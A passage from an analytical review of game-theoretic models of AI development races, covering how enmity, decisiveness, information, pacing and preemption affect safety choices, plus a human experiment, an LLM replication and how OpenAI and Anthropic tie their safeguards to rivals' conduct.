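Each such win replaces a payoff of (1 − e)s with one of s, a gain of es. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′), and the solution is

s(x) = x / (1 + e(n − 1)),

or 1 if this is larger. Safety therefore rises with capability. With two developers and an enmity of 0.5, a developer with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with 0.9 chooses 0.6.

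The even spread of capabilities keeps the formula simple. If G(x) is the probability that a given rival's capability is below x, the same steps give

s(x) = ∫₀ˣ [G(c)/G(x)]^(e(n−1)) dc,

again up to a maximum of 1. The ratio in brackets is below 1, so a larger exponent lowers the integral. More enmity therefore makes every type less careful, or leaves its safety unchanged, for any smooth distribution. Since the most capable developer still wins, risk can't fall, so the effect of enmity on risk has a sure sign.

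More capable developers choose more safety if ln G is concave, as it is when capabilities are evenly spread, but not under every distribution. If many rivals are bunched around one level of capability, a developer at that level can overtake many of them with a small cut in safety. It may then choose less safety than a weaker developer below the bunch.

Adding a developer can raise or lower the chance of disaster. An extra rival makes a developer of any given capability less careful, but with more developers the winner is likely to be more capable, and more capable developers are safer. With T = 1 + e(n − 1), the chance of disaster is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)T) if µ is below T, and (T/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is as follows:

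| Weight of capability, µ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 56% | 19% | 8.3% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Five developers | 72% | 44% | 17% | 4.0% | 1.3% |

Armstrong and colleagues write that more developers certainly make things worse when µ is low. But by their formula, going from two developers to three slightly lowers risk even at low µ if enmity is below one seventh. A larger µ always lowers risk, because it makes the winner more capable on average without changing what a developer of a given capability does.

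Policy can do little about µ but may be able to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losers then mind a rival's win less, because they value some of the causes that receive the money. In the model, the pledge has exactly the same effect as a cut in enmity. Suppose developers pledge half the prize and value donated money half as much as their own. An enmity of 0.5 then falls to 0.33. With two developers and µ = 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 50 percent.

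### Where a developer that is far behind gives up

When two developers know each other's capabilities, the laggard's response to the leader's safety level can change direction. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the laggard must choose safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the laggard competes only if s is above Δ/e.

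With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is 0.4. As the leader cuts its safety from 0.8 towards 0.4, the laggard cuts its own from 0.6 towards 0.2. If the leader goes below 0.4, the laggard gives up. Its payoff is then the same at every safety level at which it loses. If it cared even slightly about its own safety, it would jump to full safety.

A loser's safety matters when its system is dangerous too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model so that the chance of avoiding disaster is a weighted average of the two developers' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's. The paper proves that a more capable developer still chooses a higher score, and notes that weak developers choose full safety when γ and enmity are low enough.

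When each developer knows only its own capability and the highest score always wins, we can solve for the equilibrium exactly. The weakest type never wins, so it gains nothing by rushing and chooses full safety whenever γ and enmity are both below 1. These are the safety levels with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1.

| Capability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's safety counts | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
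| The loser's safety has a weight of one quarter | 1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

In the second row, safety falls until capability reaches about 0.36 and then rises, while the score rises throughout. The strategy is therefore monotone if the action is the score, but not if it is the safety level.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety counts for more, because each developer then bears less of the risk created by its own haste. In this exact solution, the sign of the effect depends on enmity. Moving a quarter of the weight to the loser's safety raises the chance of disaster from 65 to 67 percent when enmity is 0.9, but lowers it from 56 to 23 percent when enmity is 0.5. At moderate enmity, weak developers have a strong reason to be careful, which puts less pressure on slightly more capable ones.

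### Adding luck to the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let luck affect who wins. If two developers have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The parameter m measures the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which luck plays no part. A less decisive race gives developers less reason to cut safety. When enmity is 0.9, µ = 1.44 and neither side knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 20 percent without luck, 11 percent at m = 10, 1 percent at m = 5 and zero at m = 4.

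The results differ in how firmly the paper establishes them.

| Change | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More decisive race | Risk rises (proved) | Risk rises (derived from a formula) | Risk is higher at the decisive extreme than at m near 0 (proved); in between, computed |
| More enmity | Safety falls (from a formula) | Safety falls (from a formula) | Safety falls (computed) |
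| Loser's safety counts for more | Risk rises (proved) | Risk rises (computed at high enmity) | Risk rises (computed at high enmity) |

They also state a proposition for all three cases that a higher average cost of disaster never makes the race less safe.

When each side knows both capabilities, the effect of enmity on safety has a short proof. If developer 1's best safety level is below 1, it satisfies

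m(1 − P)(s₁ − (1 − e)s₂) = 1.

The left side rises with s₁ and e and falls with s₂. Developer 1's best safety level therefore falls with enmity and rises with its rival's safety level, so safety levels are strategic complements, even for the laggard. In the earlier contest with known costs, the laggard's effort was a substitute because a developer spends the same effort whether or not it wins. Here a developer bears the danger of its own haste only if it wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove there is only one equilibrium without randomisation, so more enmity lowers both safety levels or leaves them unchanged.

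The same condition explains why they could prove less about decisiveness, m. On the left side of the condition, a higher m makes each unit of score count for more, which favours haste, but it also makes a clear leader more certain to win, which lets the leader take more care. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with m but declines slightly once m exceeds about 20.

The results for private information need more caution because the formula behind them seems to be exact only when there is no luck. If both developers are certain to be equally capable, it can't matter whether each knows its own capability. With m = 4 and an enmity of 1, the contest and the formula for developers who know nothing then both give each developer a safety level of 0.5, but the formula for private information gives 0.35. That formula treats luck as part of capability, although in the contest luck acts on the score.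 The formula therefore overstates risk in at least one case, which weakens the paper's finding that publishing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is highly decisive.

### A public promise by a developer with a secret capability

Suppose A commits to a safety level a, whatever its capability turns out to be, and B knows the promise but not A's capability. B has capability x and chooses safety s. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on s, B's payoff is

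(s − (1 − e)a) · H(x − s + a),

where H(z) is the probability that A's capability, adjusted for luck, is below z. If ln H is concave, the logarithm of this payoff has increasing differences in s and a. B's best safety level then never falls when A promises more safety, whatever B's capability and the level of enmity. Adding luck of the kind that Emery-Xu and colleagues use preserves this property.

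Without luck and with A's capability evenly spread, B's best choice of safety is (x + (2 − e)a)/2, where x is B's capability, a is the safety A promises and e is the level of enmity. This holds as long as the result is at most 1 and B is neither sure to win nor sure to lose. For example, when e is 0.5, µ is 1 and B's capability is 0.6, B raises its safety from 0.6 to 0.75 if A raises its promise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 52 to 33 percent. Risk falls in this case for every capability of B and every level of enmity, even though A's restraint makes B more likely to win.

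The condition on H can fail when a rival is either weak or strong with little in between, as in the example where A's slowdown made B hasty. A rumoured breakthrough by A could create that kind of uncertainty, because B wouldn't know whether A had made it. A's promise to go slower could then lead B to take more risk.

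## A race in which developers see and answer each other's moves over time

In almost all the models so far, each developer chooses once. In a race that lasts for years, developers watch each other and choose again, and every choice changes their positions when they next choose. Speeds can therefore be strategic complements within each period without being complements in the race as a whole.

To see this, let x₁ and x₂ be today's speeds and K₁ and K₂ the capabilities that two developers have already reached. Developer 1 earns u(x₁,x₂) today, and its position tomorrow is worth v(K₁ + x₁, K₂ + x₂). The cross-derivative of its whole payoff is

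u₁₂ + v₁₂.

In the earlier complements game, each developer's cross-derivative, u₁₂, is 1. Suppose the developers then compete for a prize of 216, each with a chance of winning equal to its share of total capability, and today's speeds take them to capabilities of 4 and 2. The contest adds 2 to the leader's cross-derivative and subtracts 2 from the laggard's, giving 3 for the leader and −1 for the laggard. With the prize, the laggard therefore speeds up when the leader slows, whereas it would slow down too if only today's profits mattered.

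### Plans for positions that never arise

In a game with several periods, a strategy specifies what a player would do in every position that might arise. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies are best replies to each other from every position, including those the players never reach. Echenique (2004), in *Extensive-Form Games and Strategic Complementarities*, proved that games of strategic complements over time have a lowest and a highest subgame-perfect equilibrium, just as one-shot games of strategic complements have a lowest and a highest equilibrium. To meet his definition of such a game, payoffs must be quasisupermodular and have single crossing from every position onwards. Echenique found that surprisingly few games do.

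A two-period race shows why. Each developer goes slowly or fast in each period, and its plan includes what it will do in the second period if it went slowly in the first and its rival went fast.

The conditions hold only if a developer that has fallen behind, by going slowly in the first period while its rival went fast, is exactly indifferent between catching up and staying slow. If going fast were strictly better in that position, quasisupermodularity would require that changing the plan for that position from "slow" to "fast" also raise the developer's payoff when it goes fast in the first period. But then the position never arises, so the change has no effect. Going slowly can't be strictly better either. If the rival goes slowly at first, the position again never arises and the change doesn't lower the developer's payoff, so by single crossing it can't lower the payoff when the rival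 goes fast.

Feng and Sabarwal (2019), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2×2 Games*, prove that such a game has zero probability of meeting Echenique's definition if its payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. But the definition is stricter than many results on complements require. Vives and Vravosinos note that these results need only rising best replies, whatever the payoffs look like. Feng and Sabarwal find that games with rising best replies are far more common and still have a lowest and a highest subgame-perfect equilibrium.

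The table shows one developer's total payoff in the example. For the other developer, the first two numbers in each of the two middle rows swap places.

| First period | Both slow in second period | Only rival fast | Only this developer fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| Only rival fast | 5 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Only this developer fast | −2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Both fast | 8 | 0 | −4 | 4 |

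If this developer has fallen behind, it gains 8 by catching up, whatever its rival does next, so the payoffs violate Echenique's definition. Best replies still never fall, because each developer does best to go slowly in the first period and then copy the rival's first-period move in the second, whatever the rival plans.

Feng and Sabarwal show that when no two outcomes give a player the same payoff, its replies can rise everywhere only if its second move repeats its rival's first along the path of any best reply. So a developer's replies can't rise everywhere if its second move depends instead on what it expects the rival to do next.

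### Strategies that depend only on the current position

Economists have obtained more general results by restricting players to Markov strategies, which depend only on the current state of the game. In an AI race, the state might be the two developers' capabilities. Feng and Sabarwal credit 1996 papers by Amir and by Curtat with sufficient conditions for such games, including some on the probabilities of moving between states. Vives developed the approach further in *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games*.

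When a single number describes the state and a higher number is better for both players, the expected value of tomorrow's state is a weighted sum, over all levels z, of the chance that the state ends up above z. If each of these chances has increasing differences in the two speeds, so does the expected value of the future, and the two speeds remain complements today.

That could describe labs that build on a shared pool of published findings, where one lab's work makes the other's more productive, but it doesn't describe a race for a fixed prize, where a rival's progress makes a developer's position worse.

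### A laggard that gives up

When developers see and answer each other's moves, the gap between them affects how hard they both try. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied such races in two papers, the later of which is *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987). Fudenberg and Koh group these papers with work on preemption, leapfrogging and the discouragement of laggards in races where firms observe each other's progress.

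A small example shows how discouragement works. Two developers compete for a prize of 100 over a series of rounds. A developer's chance of winning a round equals its share of the total effort in that round, and effort costs 1 per unit. The leader needs one more win.

If the laggard also needs only one, the round is worth 100 to each. Each spends 25 and expects a net payoff of 25. If the laggard needs two, winning the round only brings it level, which is worth 25. The leader gets 100 if it wins the round and expects 25 if it loses, so the round is worth 75 to it. Working backwards gives the following efforts.

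| Wins the laggard still needs | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's effort in this round | 25 | 14.1 | 1.4 |
| Laggard's effort in this round | 25 | 4.7 | 0.07 |
| Laggard's chance of winning the prize | 50% | 12.5% | 0.6% |

As the gap grows, the laggard almost stops trying and the leader also reduces its effort. A pause by the leader reverses this. If the laggard needs two wins and the leader sits out a round, the laggard draws level with almost no effort, and each then exerts an effort of 25. Total expected effort over the rest of the race rises from 31 to 50. A leader's pause can therefore make the later race more intense, even if the laggard doesn't speed up during the pause.

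### Racing and pacing under a shared danger

The model of Harris and Vickers has no disaster that could hurt both sides. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms share a hazard that depends on how far the more capable one is past a safety threshold. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The threshold advances at a rate g, below the full speed of 1, so a firm can stay on it by going at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Until a disaster ends all profits, firm 1 earns

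exp(αK₁ − βK₂)

at each moment, with α > β > 0. A firm's own capability raises its profit at the proportional rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at the rate β. Firms discount the future at a rate r, which is greater than α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on equilibria in Markov strategies and compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, tied firms pace once they are on the threshold. If they are a little above it, they pause until the threshold rises to their level. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses whether to let it catch up.

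When a firm on the threshold slows from full speed to g, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β) if its rival slows too and by (1 − g)α if the rival keeps racing. Slowing also lets the firm avoid the hazard of the race. That hazard may rise over time, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an effective hazard, the constant rate that would leave the value of racing from the threshold unchanged. Comparing the effective hazard with the two losses of growth gives three regions.

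| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Equilibrium | Lasting pacing impossible |
| Between the two cutoffs | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when a rival's capability does more harm. This harm did not appear in the one-shot formula for the slope of a reply, but it matters here because a firm can make its own restraint depend on its rival's.

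### The same slowdown with two different results

Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, at a rate that makes the effective hazard 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. The leader starts on the threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival starts at 0.1. One option for the leader is to pace until the rival catches up.

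If the rival always races, the leader will have to resume racing after the tie, having gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. In that case, slowing down gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, less than the 0.3448 from racing at once. If both firms instead pace after the tie, the formula for the leader's payoff gives 0.3699.

| Leader's payoff | Rival always races | Both pace once tied |
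|---|---|---|
| Leader paces until the tie | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| Leader races from the start | 0.345 | 0.345 |

The effect of the leader's slowdown on risk also depends on what the firms do after the tie. If both firms race from the start, the chance of disaster is 80 percent within the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability. If the leader paces until the tie and both then race, the chance within that time is 64 percent, and disaster is still certain eventually. If both pace after the tie, there is no disaster. The payoff functions, the technology and the leader's first move are the same in the last two cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the slowdown is worthwhile.

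If the firms start level, one firm's slowdown has no direct effect on risk, because a rival that keeps racing advances the frontier just as far. The slowdown can lower risk only by changing what the rival does.

The leader's willingness to wait also depends on how far behind its rival is. In the example, the leader gains by waiting for a rival that is 0.1 behind if both will pace afterwards. When the gap exceeds about 0.29, the leader earns more by racing forever than by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a leader that races on at one gap would also race on at any wider gap. A laggard that wants lasting restraint therefore has a reason to hurry until it catches up, and export controls that slow the laggard could make the leader less willing to wait.

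### Which changes favour pacing

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster progress in safety, a higher hazard at every distance above the threshold, and greater patience all have effects with a sure sign. Each change weakly widens the range of conditions in which the pacing profile is an equilibrium and weakly narrows the range in which the racing profile is one.

A higher hazard makes racing worth less and does not change the value of pacing on the threshold. Patience gives more weight to the later part of a race, when firms are further above the threshold and the hazard is higher. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience makes no difference.

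Faster safety progress makes racing less dangerous by keeping racing firms closer to the threshold, but it also lets pacing firms grow faster. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the effective hazard from 0.9 to 0.62. The upper cutoff falls from 1 to 0.6, below the hazard, so racing stops being an equilibrium.

To prove that the effect on growth always dominates, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard is concave above the threshold. Without this assumption, the sign can reverse. Suppose the hazard is 20 times the square of the distance above the threshold, with α, β and r as before. At g = 0.5, two tied firms get 0.400 from pacing forever and 0.372 from racing. At g = 0.9, they get 0.476 from pacing and 0.481 from racing, so either firm would race. At this higher g, racing firms move away from the threshold so slowly that they face almost no danger for a long time. Whether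 faster safety research helps firms hold back depends on the shape of the hazard just above the threshold, which nobody has measured for AI.

Even with a concave hazard, better safety research may not end a race. In the example, if the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance, racing remains an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's results extends beyond exponential profits to profits that rise at a proportional rate of at least α with a firm's own capability and never rise with its rival's. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, firms can sustain lasting pacing exactly when each prefers it to a mutual race at every point. They do so by threatening to race forever if anyone stops pacing. That threat depends on the history of the game, so it isn't a Markov strategy.

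### Progress that rivals can't see

A firm that threatens to race if its rival does can carry out the threat only after it notices the rival racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks a slowdown can build a lead during the lag before deployment, and it keeps that lead when its rival starts to race.

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold and the other numbers are as in their example. Pacing is worth 0.400. Breaking it is worth 0.345 with no disclosure lag, 0.382 with a lag of 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 with a lag of 1, so firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.61. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing at any lag. If it is below the lower cutoff, they can't sustain pacing even with immediate disclosure.

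Firms in the middle region can therefore gain by letting outsiders report on their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator that works inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### When a laggard gambles on an unsafe technology

A change that favours pacing does not necessarily lower the risk of disaster. A more hazardous technology causes more disasters if firms race anyway. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find both effects in a race between two states.

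Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance a level in each period. It can wait or use any version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state below the highest level of knowledge is more likely to cause a disaster with them. Both states get a payoff of −1 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them and is less than 1.

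When two states are tied at the middle level and neither uses the technology until it is safe, each has an even chance of losing and expects a loss of e/2. Suppose one of them considers using a weaker version now. Let w be the chance that this ends the race, by victory or disaster, and δ the chance that it causes a disaster. The state saves an expected we/2 and adds an expected loss of δ. It therefore waits as long as

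we ≤ 2δ.

More enmity makes the gamble more attractive, as does a more effective technology.

A laggard faces a worse gamble because the weaker version is the best it has, so it understands that version less well and is more likely to cause a disaster with it. Stafford and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of learning, the product of w and e determines whether a close race is safer. If the product is moderately above 2δ, the laggard waits until it has caught up and both states then take risks, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If the product is high enough, the laggard takes risks while it is still behind. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance at a lower risk.

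The laggard in the example with rounds gave up because effort took resources and was unlikely to succeed. Here the only drawback of trying is the risk of disaster, so a laggard with a usable technology and a bitter enemy may keep trying. Helping the laggard catch up or holding it back could each raise or lower that risk.

The effect of safety improvements on the risk of disaster has no sure sign either. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the laggard refuses to use its most powerful version when the chance of disaster per use is between about 17 and 20 percent. Just below 17 percent, both the laggard and the leader use their most powerful versions. A small safety improvement that takes the chance below 17 percent therefore raises the overall risk of disaster. Once both states use their most powerful versions at every stage, further improvements lower that risk.

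Stafford and colleagues find that enmity is the exception, since more of it either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. When there are several equilibria, all these comparisons use the one with the lowest risk, which assumes that rivals coordinate on it.

### Deploying first because the rival is about to

David Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter anyone. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π. The leader then gets a share 1 − S of its value V, and the follower gets S. If deployment fails, each loses D. The payoffs are

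(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I for the leader, and

SπV − (1 − π)D for the follower.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)π],

whatever the size of D. Suppose I is 1, π is 0.8, D is 20 and the winner takes everything. The players then want to deploy first once V passes 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If D doubles, the upper end rises to 11.25 and the lower end stays where it is.

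But the comparison assumes that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will. Take V = 3. A player that expects its rival to deploy loses 2.6 by going first and 4 by going second, so it goes first. A player that expects its rival to wait also loses 2.6 by deploying, but loses nothing by waiting. Within the suicide region, a player's best reply is therefore to do what it expects its rival to do. A larger D widens the range in which mutual waiting is possible, which agrees with Fudenberg and Koh's result that a higher hazard favours pacing. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. If so, deterrence fails as much because of what players expect of each other as because they share the disaster.

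The size of the disaster, D, no longer cancels if each player thinks itself safer than its rival. Suppose a player believes its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. If D is 20, going first is worth an extra (0.8 − 0.7) × 20 = 2. This exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so a player that expects its rival to deploy would rather go first even if AGI had no commercial value. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and a larger disaster then makes deployment more attractive to each.

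Both of Tan's remedies have a sure sign in the model, because each raises the threshold value at which players rush to deploy. One is a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, and the other is a larger share of the prize for the follower. A follower's share of four-ninths would raise the threshold in the example from 1.25 to 11.25, which maximises the players' joint payoff. A deposit would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to do the same, and Tan concedes that nobody could afford that if the disaster were global ruin.

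Tan is also less optimistic about transparency than Fudenberg and Koh. Monitoring can calm a race as long as it shows that the rival is far from deployment. Near the end, monitoring could show a laggard that it is about to lose everything and prompt the laggard to deploy an unsafe system first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no single deployment ends the race, so a firm that learns it is behind still has time to catch up.

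## How people and AI companies respond when a rival slows down or speeds up

A laggard that learns how far behind it is speeds up in some models and gives up in others. Economists can derive whether a competitor will speed up or slow down in response to a rival from assumptions about payoffs, but only evidence about real people and companies can show which assumptions hold.

### A laboratory race between people

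*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of people ran rival companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also paid a small amount.

| A player's payoff in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
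|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the company with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

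The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that participants would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a separate gambling task would predict who chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. The rate was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later.

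All the findings about replies come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers turned to after those predictions failed. The clearest finding is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival did. Among players that had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the regression that the researchers had registered, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the figure is only 1.3, with a p-value of 0.057, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

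The round payoffs don't explain this response, because choosing Unsafe adds 1.4 to a player's payoff whatever the rival does. Within a round, the choices are therefore neither complements nor substitutes, but the prize does link them. Suppose two players are half a step apart, both know the round is the last, and there are no setbacks. If the leader chooses Safe, the laggard can gain 50 points by choosing Unsafe and drawing level. If the leader chooses Unsafe, the laggard loses either way. The leader, by contrast, gains 50 points from choosing Unsafe only if the laggard also chooses it. Contest theory predicts the same asymmetry between a favourite and an underdog.

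The measured replies show little, if any, of that asymmetry. A rival's Unsafe choice had a somewhat stronger effect on players who were ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that a player would have to be almost three steps behind before the effect disappeared. People therefore seem to have treated Unsafe choices as complements in nearly every position. They may have been matching their rival's choices, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, instead of calculating their chances of winning.

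The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The p-value was 0.048, and it rose to 0.113 when the regression left out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates have those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of position is hard to interpret because reckless players move ahead faster.

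A rival may have chosen Unsafe because the player had done so earlier, so the regressions can't show whether the player was responding to the rival or had provoked it. A computer opponent that chose at random would solve this. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, so the results are weak evidence about how developers who fear a shared catastrophe would respond to each other.

### The same race between language models

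In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They then measured how much a player's last move, its rival's last move, the gap, the risk level and the round each helped predict the player's next choice.

| | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Predictive weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
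| Humans | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its rival's last move was of little use in predicting its choices. A player's average level of caution therefore doesn't show how its choices change with its rival's. The predictive weights also don't show whether a rival's Unsafe move makes a player more or less likely to choose Unsafe. When Pham and colleagues estimated that direction, several models responded weakly or in the opposite direction from people, and some repeated the same choice so often that no estimate for them was reliable.

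A large weight on the rival's last move can appear even when a player isn't responding to the rival. Claude Opus 5 and its copy both chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The rival's last move therefore predicted the next choice only because both players were reacting to the same risk level.

A player's position in the race had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in the lead. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when it was last and 63 percent when it was in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal, too, arises because reckless players end up in front.

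A model can also choose a move without knowing the state of the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the game correctly only 22 percent of the time. Pham and colleagues treat all their findings as exploratory. Their results show no common sign for how language models respond to a rival, while the human results somewhat favor complements.

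### Company policies as stated replies

AI companies have published rules that depend on what their rivals do. These rules mostly concern safeguards, but weaker safeguards usually allow a faster release.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements in an area where another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

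This makes safeguards complements, because weak safeguards at a rival can lead OpenAI to weaken its own. One justification is that people who want to misuse AI can choose the least protected system, so a strong filter on one system prevents less harm when a similar system has none. The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two developers both followed the rule, neither could go below the other. Only a developer that didn't follow the rule could start a decline, and those that did would have to keep their safeguards stronger than that developer's.

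The shorter version in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the same safeguards against abuse of the clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism. An obvious weakness is that OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations on its own.

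Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for joint action. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable systems, such as security against the best-equipped states. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

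The replacement is a set of promises that depend on what competitors do. They appear in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. The first two promises apply to "highly capable" models, which include systems able to replace the company's own researchers.

| Situation | Anthropic's stated reply |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong case for safety, or until the lead is gone |
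| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would strongly consider pausing |

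These replies also slope upwards. Anthropic promises the most restraint when its rivals are careful or far behind, and it may drop that restraint when they catch up. But the second promise depends on the least careful competitor. If two of five rivals are careless and only one reforms, the promise still doesn't apply. Anthropic's stated reply to one rival's improvement can therefore be zero until the last careless rival improves.

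Defenders and critics disagree about how much changed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that earlier versions already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. On that reading, the pause was always conditional and the new text is more open about it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. If they are right, the change also weakened other companies' reasons to make such promises.

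### Why a stated policy is weak evidence

Companies write and interpret these policies, and can change them. Anthropic revised its own eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Key clauses use words such as "could" and "strongly consider", and Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

A company can also gain by announcing a response that it wouldn't carry out. For instance, a promise to match a rival's speed can slow the rival even when the company would prefer to go faster afterwards. Because a company may make such an announcement to influence its rival, the announcement is poor evidence of what the company will do later.

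Actions are better evidence, but they need a comparison too. Anthropic counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. They may have been imitating Anthropic, but governments have since begun to require such frameworks, and companies that expected this had their own reason to write one.

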